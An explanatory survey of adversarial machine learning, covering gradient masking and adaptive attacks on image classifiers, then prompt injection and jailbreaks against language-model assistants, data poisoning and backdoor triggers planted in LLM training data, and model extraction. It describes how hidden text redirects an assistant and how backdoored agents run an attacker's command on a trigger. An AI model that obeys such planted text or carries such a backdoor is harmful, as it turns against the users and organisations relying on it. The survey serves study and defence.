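Multiplying every parameter of the toy classifier by 100 changes none of its decisions, and an attacker still needs the same four brightness steps to flip one. But the picture's score is now 50 instead of 0.5, so the computer rounds its probability to 1 and the slope of the loss becomes zero. An attack that follows the gradient then can't tell how to change the picture. Researchers call this *gradient masking*, and some defences cause it by accident, others on purpose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports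 the problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made the standard attack work much better.

In an *adaptive* attack, the attacker knows exactly how a particular defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it includes a step with no useful gradient, the attacker substitutes a similar, smoother step when calculating the gradient. Hardly any papers on defences included tests against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020.

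In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what its inventors had claimed. Most added no robustness. The inventors of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

The original tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a quantity that was only loosely related to whether the model was fooled, so even an attack that maximised it perfectly could have failed. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, identified the component the defence depended on, and attacked that component. They also found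 that several defences made adversarial training less effective when combined with it, because the attack used in training was too weak.

Tramèr and colleagues leave open the possibility that some of the underlying ideas might help in another form, but supporters of those ideas would have to show this against a strong adaptive attack.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein tried to automate at least a minimum test. Their *AutoAttack* runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that withstood the earlier ones. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third looks for the smallest change to a picture that changes the model's classification. The fourth uses only queries to the model, not gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

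They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case, a version that needed slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The basic version lowered the figure by more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

RobustBench, a leaderboard by Croce and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and fixes the perturbation bounds in advance. Its organisers run the test themselves and publish a lower score if an outside attack produces one. They exclude defences that have zero gradients, use random components, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack is reliable against these.

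This restriction partly answers an objection from Tramèr and colleagues, who insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A fixed test can rank models that are similar enough, but it can't establish that an unusual defence works. Even for ordinary models, its scores may be too high. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Another defence, *diffusion purification*, uses an image generator to clean up a picture before classification. Talluri reports that its apparent robustness collapsed when Kassis and colleagues calculated the gradients correctly and tested enough random draws.

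### What robustness costs

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of an ordinary model for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The figures below are their average shortfalls in clean accuracy relative to ordinary models, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

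| Test and bound | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
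| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The best ordinary models often use a stronger architecture, so comparing models with the same architecture gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. But for a company that could buy the best ordinary model instead, the relevant comparison is with that model, and the gap is larger. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model makes about 50 errors on 10,000 unaltered pictures, while the most robust model makes about 640.

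About half of the architecture matches are approximate, and the approximate ones look unreliable on CIFAR-100. Bunzel reports that the top CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its match. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the paper's figure for the same matched design on CIFAR-10, so the two datasets may have been mixed up. The 14.0-point gap for exact matches is probably more accurate, although it is based on only ten models.

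Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures partly because it discourages models from using fragile patterns that also help classify those pictures. Researchers still disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The accuracy gap has narrowed over the years, and two of the 186 models exceed their matched baselines by about 0.4 points each.

### Newer results and a possible ceiling

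The leading CIFAR-10 model combines two pieces of work. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large network on 500 million samples, most of them from an image generator, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then added a step to the trained network that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit and raised robust accuracy to 75.28%. The same method also ranks first on CIFAR-100, with 44.78%, and on ImageNet, with 62.12% at the smaller bound of 4/255.

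The added step has zero slope wherever it replaces a value, which is a reason for some caution given the history of gradient masking. Amini and colleagues tried an attack adapted to the step, but on a much smaller network.

Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for a randomised model that had no adversarial training. The test was a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with gradients averaged over 20 draws, and the best earlier result under it was 71.29%. RobustBench excludes randomised models, so this isn't a new RobustBench record. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws for such defences. After the collapse of diffusion purification, it would also be sensible to wait for an outside attack.

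Larger networks and more data will not close the gap without a huge amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes, on different amounts and qualities of data, and fitted curves to the results. The curves flatten out near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level with their method would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

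The benchmark may be responsible for much of the last 10%. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the 73.71% model got wrong, and on this basis the team judged that 727 no longer showed their original class clearly. In 39% of the 727, most of the human viewers and the network chose the same wrong class. Pictures that no longer clearly show their original class are a poor test of whether a model can recognise it, and leaving out all 727 raises the model's score to 79.49%. The three viewers were a small panel and had a stake in the result, but their average accuracy would be about 90% if they had got all the other pictures right, which matches the level at which the curves flatten.

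### What a robustness score promises outside its bound

A robust accuracy of 75.28% means that, for about three quarters of the test pictures, a particular set of attacks failed to cause an error with changes of up to 8/255. It doesn't measure robustness to larger changes. When Mądry and colleagues tested their handwritten-digit network against larger changes, its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes passed the limit used in training.

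The score also doesn't cover other kinds of change. The stickers on the stop sign, for example, alter a few regions by far more than the limit of eight levels per pixel. Dai and colleagues, cited by Talluri, tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging option, the models did worse than random guessing. An average score also doesn't show which pictures make up the unprotected quarter, and robust training can help some groups less than others.

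Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether models that ignore invisible changes to an image also classify images more as people do. They took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers and searched the output of an image generator for pictures that two of them labelled differently, such as a lion for one and a race car for the other. This gave 1,008 pictures, covering every pairing of the four models and eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgments per picture.

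On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers in a pair. But a classifier that grouped pictures as people do could have scored far above the others, and none did, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

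Reznik and colleagues avoided that constraint in a second test by showing the same pictures to 17 other robust models that had played no part in creating them. On average, the models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between participants. The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it cannot show whether robust training brings models closer to people, as some earlier experiments suggest. Among the 17 models, the researchers found no significant link between accuracy under attack and agreement with people.

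## Why are language models harder to secure than image classifiers?

Image classifiers are easier to defend because every test picture has one correct label and the attacker may change the picture only within a fixed bound. Even so, attacks fool the best CIFAR-10 model about a quarter of the time. A language model accepts any text, and there is often no single correct answer to check its output against. Many language models also work as *agents* that can send emails, run code or change files, so an attacker who fools one can do much more than cause a wrong label.

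### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break the developer's rules, as when a customer gets the bank's assistant to explain how to forge a payslip. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by an outsider, through material that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, a loan applicant could hide text in a letter that makes the assistant recommend approval when a loan officer asks it to summarise the letter.

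Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different remedies. A bank can close the account of a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its assistant, but an attacker who hides instructions in a web page doesn't need an account. A jailbreaker also sees every reply and can rephrase the request until it works. An attacker using prompt injection often sees no replies, but the victim may never notice the attack.

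Not all developers use the terms this way. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions "direct" prompt injection, which is close to a jailbreak. It calls prompt injection "indirect" when it arrives through a tool, for example in an email or web page.

### Instructions and data in one stream

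A user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's author could have added a line, in white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads the page to mention a gardening prize the author never won.

The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page into one text. It splits this text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them to the model as one sequence. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. After a few hundred rounds, the user has a good summary of how to grow tomatoes, by a prize-winning gardener.

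The hidden line works without a break-in because training has taught the model to follow requests that appear in text. Developers can make the model less likely to follow the line by putting markers around the page and training it to treat everything between them as material to summarise. But the markers are tokens too, and the software does not enforce the model's learned response to them.

Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Websites send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's entry straight into a command, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. Programmers solved this with *parameterised queries*, in which the site sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's entry separately. The database then treats the entry as data, even if it contains SQL.

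David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) against expecting the cure for SQL injection to work for language models. A language model has no separate slot for data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable. OpenAI conceded the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

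### Harder to define, to solve and to evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), argue that the move from classifiers to language models has made progress harder to achieve and to measure, and warn that another decade of work may bring little of it. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, helped break 13 image defences in 2020. The 2026 version, *Position*, is blunter. Its subtitle states that the field "is not making any progress" on language models.

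They first claim that the problems are harder to define. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image stays within a set bound and the classifier mislabels it, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the output is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. For example, a jailbroken model may give instructions for a bomb that wouldn't work, and most people could not tell.

The attacker's text has no natural limit either. Image researchers have to limit how much an attacker can change an image so that its original label stays correct. Bomb-making instructions are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers have little reason to rule out any prompt. They exclude only trivial cases, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker already has. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. This would be a pointless test of an image classifier,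 since anyone can train one to give wrong answers. But a retrained language model may produce dangerous information that is new to the attacker.

The problems are also harder to solve, because neither attackers nor defenders have a good way to search for the worst input. An attacker can change an image's pixels slightly, using the gradient of the loss to choose each change, but can't change a word by a small amount. Harm also has no formula from which to compute a gradient, so automated attacks optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to the request. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random.

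The vast number of possible prompts, which they also blame, can't be the main reason. The usual bound on adversarial changes lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different pictures. A prompt would need about 800 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary to offer as many possibilities. Searching the pictures is easy only because the gradient shows how to change each value.

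The best defences for image classifiers rely on conditions that don't hold for language models. Adversarial training needs something close to the most damaging change to the input at every step. Without a reliable way to search for that change, developers of language models have to train mostly against attacks they already know. Randomised smoothing guarantees that a classifier's answer won't change within a certain distance of an image, but there is no agreed distance between prompts that an attacker has to stay within.

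Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study as evidence that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, but this part of the argument may be going out of date. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI has since trained a language model, GPT-Red, to generate attacks. A model that writes attacks in ordinary language can search for them without gradients or a human expert.

Finally, attacks and defences are harder to evaluate. Researchers commonly use a second language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attacks produce harmful text and the judge flags 70 of them. A defence that uses the same judge as a filter will block those 70. The judge misses the other 30, so the measured success rate is zero, while the true rate is 3%. A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect safety score, so a fair test has to measure usefulness too, and a language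 model has no fixed list of tasks on which to measure it.

Outsiders also can't always tell what they have tested. Companies update their models without notice and surround them with filters and extra instructions, which can affect the results a good deal. In its September 2026 *system card* (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models did. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own chat site improved the results.

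All this applies more to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. A log can show whether an agent sent an unauthorised email. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of an injection is often clear, although their summary table still lists defining success as a difficulty for injection. It is harder to build a realistic test, with working email, files and other tools. Many studies simulate these and use a language model to judge whether the attack succeeded.

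### Four replies

*Position* describes four more hopeful views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have stopped simplifying them. They could have studied jailbreaks that add only a few words, just as they studied images with small changes, but they chose to consider real attackers. This is a fair account of how the field changed, but it doesn't make the new problems any easier to measure. Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or advance scientific understanding. For the second aim, they favour small, well-defined problems.

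A user can get a forbidden answer from a language model by dividing the request into innocent questions and putting the answers together. A rule that blocks only the whole answer will miss these questions, and extending it to cover them would also block ordinary chemistry homework. Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a language model only has to avoid some outputs in every context, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. That argument does not account for requests split into innocent parts.

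A third view is that companies don't need a perfectly robust model if they surround it with enough filters and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but object that outsiders can no longer test such systems rigorously. A company may reasonably accept that drawback for a chatbot, where one failure in thousands does limited harm, but it is harder to justify for an agent with access to payments.

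The last view is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that developers have made average attacks less successful but have barely improved resistance to the strongest ones. Later evidence supports this distinction. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from several laboratories defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, while developers' own tests show low and falling attack success rates.

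### Flaws in products and scores in tests

Two cases show that injection works outside the laboratory. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and email. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) explains that the flaw allowed an injection to send data out without any action by the user. In the second case, according to VentureBeat, testers showed that an injection worked against Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, even when it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic advised users to watch for suspicious actions. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, objected to this advice, arguing that non-programmers can't be expected to recognise such actions.

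OpenAI's scores have improved since then. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. If the tests were the same, the failure rate on indirect attacks fell by about a quarter in two months, but that rate was still nearly 300 times the rate for direct attacks.

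An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% after 24 attempts and about 95% after 100. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one message will probably resist a near copy, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than these figures. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe its own test environments and are not the probability of a breach in actual use.

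Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released earlier in 2026, look better still. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Real attackers can also use attacks that weren't in the sample.

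Both companies have released newer models than those the figures above describe. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed. At worst, an injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. Ordinary software should restrict those tools, because an attacker can't persuade it with text.

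David C cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The bank could apply the rule to applicants' letters as follows.

1. When a letter arrives, the software switches off every tool that the applicant would not be allowed to use.
2. The model reads the letter and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as income and the purpose of the loan.
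3. Ordinary code checks that the income is a number and that the purpose is on the bank's list.
4. A separate system, which never receives the letter itself, passes the form to a loan officer.

If the injection in the letter works, the worst result is a false entry on the form. The applicant could have achieved that by lying in the letter, so they gain nothing from the injection.

Each restriction makes the assistant less useful, as these examples for the bank show.

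| Restriction | What an injection can no longer do | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can read only one applicant's file | Reveal other customers' records | Comparisons with similar past applications |
| It can't change records or approve loans | Approve a bad loan | Automatic decisions in simple cases |
| It can't send messages or open web addresses | Send private data to an outsider | Automatic requests for missing documents |
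| An employee must confirm each action | Act without anyone's knowledge | Much of the time the assistant was meant to save |

Strict limits affect some jobs more than others. An assistant that only summarises web pages needs no other tools, so it loses almost nothing. An agent that answers email from strangers, checks its user's calendar and books meetings has to combine outside text with private data and the power to act, so strict limits would remove most of its usefulness.

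Limits on permissions also contain the damage when an agent makes a mistake, even when no one is attacking it. But they do not prevent false output. The tomato summary would still include the invented prize, and a loan officer who trusted a false summary could still approve a bad loan. Permission limits also do little against jailbreaks, because the harm is usually in the text itself.

David C therefore recommends other measures. Marking outside text as data makes injection harder. Blocking known phrases is a weak defence, because attackers can reword them endlessly. Developers should log what the model reads, writes and does, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give a warning. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

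SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and security habits improved only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies now adding language models to most of their software will repeat this pattern. David C advises that a language model may not be a good choice for a system that cannot tolerate the risk remaining after all these measures.

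## Can an attacker corrupt a model through its training data?

Prompt injection works on a finished model. An attacker who can get examples into the training data acts earlier and changes what the model learns. This is data poisoning, and it is possible because developers train on material from people they have never met, such as emails that users report as spam, or billions of web pages. (Training data can also mislead a model when nobody intends it to, which is a separate problem.)

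Some attackers want to make the model worse for everybody, for example by planting wrong labels. Others want to plant a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger*, such as a rare phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. The loan model that approved every request for exactly $7,413 had a backdoor, and the usual accuracy test didn't detect it.

### Two attacks on a toy spam filter

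Suppose a filter learns from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. It gives each word a weight:

weight = ln [ ((s + 1) / S) ÷ ((h + 1) / H) ]

Here s is the number of spam messages that contain the word, S is the total number of spam messages, and h and H are the same counts for legitimate mail. The added 1 prevents a division by zero when a word is new. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total is above zero. "Prize" appears in 300 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, so its weight is 3.31. "Meeting" appears in 20 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones, so its weight is −2.26.

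An attacker now sends 1,000 junk messages that contain "meeting". The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam, so the weight of "meeting" rises to 0.93 and the filter starts to block real invitations.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker invents a word and puts it in 40 harmless messages. The owner correctly labels these as legitimate, and the word gets a weight of −3.67. A later spam message with "prize" and the invented word scores 3.35 − 3.67 = −0.32 and gets through. The backdoor has little effect on other people's mail, so nobody complains.

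The two attacks differ in what happens when the filter learns from 100 times as much mail:

| Weight | 1,000 messages of each kind | 100,000 messages of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Meeting", before the attack | −2.26 | −2.30 |
| "Meeting", after 1,000 junk messages | 0.93 | −1.91 |
| Invented word, before the attack | 0 | 0 |
| Invented word, after 40 harmless messages | −3.67 | −3.71 |

With more training data, genuine uses of "meeting" outweigh the attacker's. But no genuine message contains the invented word, so the attacker's 40 messages remain the filter's only evidence about it, however much other mail is added. Language models do much more than count words, but experiments on them have found a similar difference.

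### Tay, and datasets that anyone could alter

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users bombarded it with abuse, it began to post racist and sexist slurs, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described Tay as an experiment in real-time machine learning. Tay became the best-known case of poisoning through user feedback, but Neowin reports that users could also tell it to repeat their words, and some of the hateful posts were repetitions rather than something it had learned.

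Tay's attackers talked to it directly. It was less clear whether an outsider could get chosen material into the huge datasets behind modern models until 2023, when Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined ten popular image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The maintainers of these datasets distribute lists of web addresses, not the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses had lapsed and were for sale, so a buyer could have replaced the pictures. For two of the datasets, each with hundreds of millions of pictures, control of 0.01% of the pictures would have cost $60 per dataset in 2023.

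Carlini and colleagues found a different weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes periodic copies of its articles that many developers train on. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a copy made before they do will keep it permanently. They estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way, though limits on editing would probably have kept the real figure lower. At the time, they knew of no attack on a web-scale dataset.

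The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets before publishing. Six of the datasets now come with *hashes*, short codes computed from each file that change if the file changes, and the most widely used download program can check them. The researchers also warned Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order or holding back each copy until editors had reviewed it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no fix.

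### Why the number of documents matters

In earlier experiments on language models, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters typically trains on about 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below. Under that assumption, an attacker has to supply more text to corrupt a larger model, so larger models are safer.

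In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

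The team measured gibberish by its *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text was already visibly garbled when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

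Other experiments in the study gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained a partly trained model further so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also *fine-tuned* a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

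If the number of poisoned documents required stays constant, attacks get easier as models grow, because larger training sets include more of the web and an attacker has more places to plant the same 250 documents.

Poisoning that lowers a model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage depended on the poisoned share of the data, as it did for "meeting" in the spam filter. Poisoning increased perplexity by a relative amount of roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share. Simple theory predicts a = 2, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth, but the fitted exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

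### Does a backdoor survive the rest of training?

Souly and colleagues' result has limits. Their largest model was small by commercial standards, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. Anthropic points out that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety rules. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

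In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues ran the missing test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer, and checked whether a trigger made the agents run an attacker's command. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt worked.

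| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally in a user's request | Rare string that someone has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Harmful backdoors can survive clean post-training, and larger models were more vulnerable within the range of sizes tested. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

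However, the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues in 2025 were not enough here. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts. These documents were shorter, so the total amount of poisoned text was about the same. We therefore can't conclude that 250 documents can make any model do anything.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor, with no trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the chosen company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training, the gap shrank from 19 points to under 3. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. This may be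 because ordinary post-training never shows the model a backdoor's trigger and so does little to correct the backdoor, whereas a general preference affects many answers. That is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and post-training data.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted hidden preferences during fine-tuning and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. That test also had no trigger. The constant-number result seems to hold best for a simple behaviour tied to a trigger that clean data doesn't contain.

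### How well do the defences work?

Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first, and that the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. But tests so far suggest that developers often can't find the poison even when they look for it.

**Provenance records** show where data came from and whether it has changed. Comparing hashes reliably detects a replaced image, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images collected in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded most of the images still available. A hash also can't show that a page was free of malicious content when the maintainers first recorded it, and a general web crawl has no trusted original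 to compare with.

**Filtering** removes suspicious examples before training. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and 100 would be too few to corrupt the model, the filter has to catch at least 99% of them. It must also avoid discarding too much good text. In a dataset of 260 million documents, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would remove 260,000 clean ones.

Graf and colleagues simulated how much text planted on other people's web pages would reach a training set. They estimated that 3.4% of pages were open to such additions, that text extraction would preserve 71.9% of the planted text, and that 5.5% of the affected pages would pass a published set of filters. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. That is a real obstacle, but an automated attacker could overcome it. The filters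 removed most pages of this type whether or not anyone had tampered with them, so they weren't detecting the poison.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed gibberish and similar poison but left in about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on their fine-tuning data, and none reliably stopped the attack. For one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and used it to filter the data. For another, they had a model paraphrase every answer. The main experiments were unusually favourable to the attacker, because every example in the dataset was poisoned. But the defenders had more information than they would have in practice, and the same kinds of filter did stop more conventional poisoning.

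Defenders have to **inspect the trained model** when they don't have its training data, which is often the case for models downloaded from the internet. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes older methods that reconstruct a likely trigger or remove parts of the network that are inactive on clean inputs. To test such ideas, Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored language models in *ToxScreen* (2026). Their defender could see the parameters and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but didn't know the trigger.

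The most successful method for finding the trigger tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. A defender guessing a three-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 would face 125 trillion possibilities. Ranking first was also sometimes weak evidence, since in one model 97% of random candidates produced the bad behaviour too. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it and found general jailbreaks instead.

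Removing parts of the network gave mixed results. Cutting half of certain components reduced one backdoor's success from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the model kept only about three-quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that made answers negative was harder to remove, and it grew stronger when the researchers cut 90% of the network. Some poisoned models scored up to 10% differently on a test of truthfulness. That difference could serve as a warning, but the researchers measured it against a matching clean model, which the defender in their scenario would not have.

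Because none of these methods is dependable, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Limits on an agent's tools contain backdoors as well as prompt injections, but they don't stop either one from producing harmful text, such as a biased product recommendation.

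## How can a model be copied by querying it?

In *model extraction*, an attacker uses a model's answers to queries to build a copy of it. Unlike data poisoning, this doesn't change the original model. Someone who copies the bank's loan model avoids the fee for each query and the cost of collecting loan records and training on them. A fraudster may want a copy to test false applications on.

### What counts as a copy

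*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classifies attackers by how closely the copy has to match the original.

The strictest aim is to recover the model's exact parameters. For many neural networks, no number of queries is enough to do this, because different parameters can produce the same outputs. Suppose one unit in a network doubles its input, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds three times the result to the score. An input of 5 then adds 30. Another unit could skip the doubling, still replace negatives with zero, and add six times the result. The two units add the same amount for every input, so an attacker who sees only outputs can't tell which one the network contains.

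A more realistic aim is *fidelity*, where the copy gives the same outputs as the original, including the wrong ones. The easiest is *accuracy*, where the copy does the task as well as the original but may make different mistakes.

Suppose the loan model is right about 950 of 1,000 applicants. A copy with perfect fidelity is wrong about the same 50 people. A copy that is wrong about a different 50 is just as accurate but agrees with the original on only 900. A rival lender wants accuracy and would prefer a copy that got 960 right, while a fraudster wants fidelity because they hope to exploit the original's mistakes.

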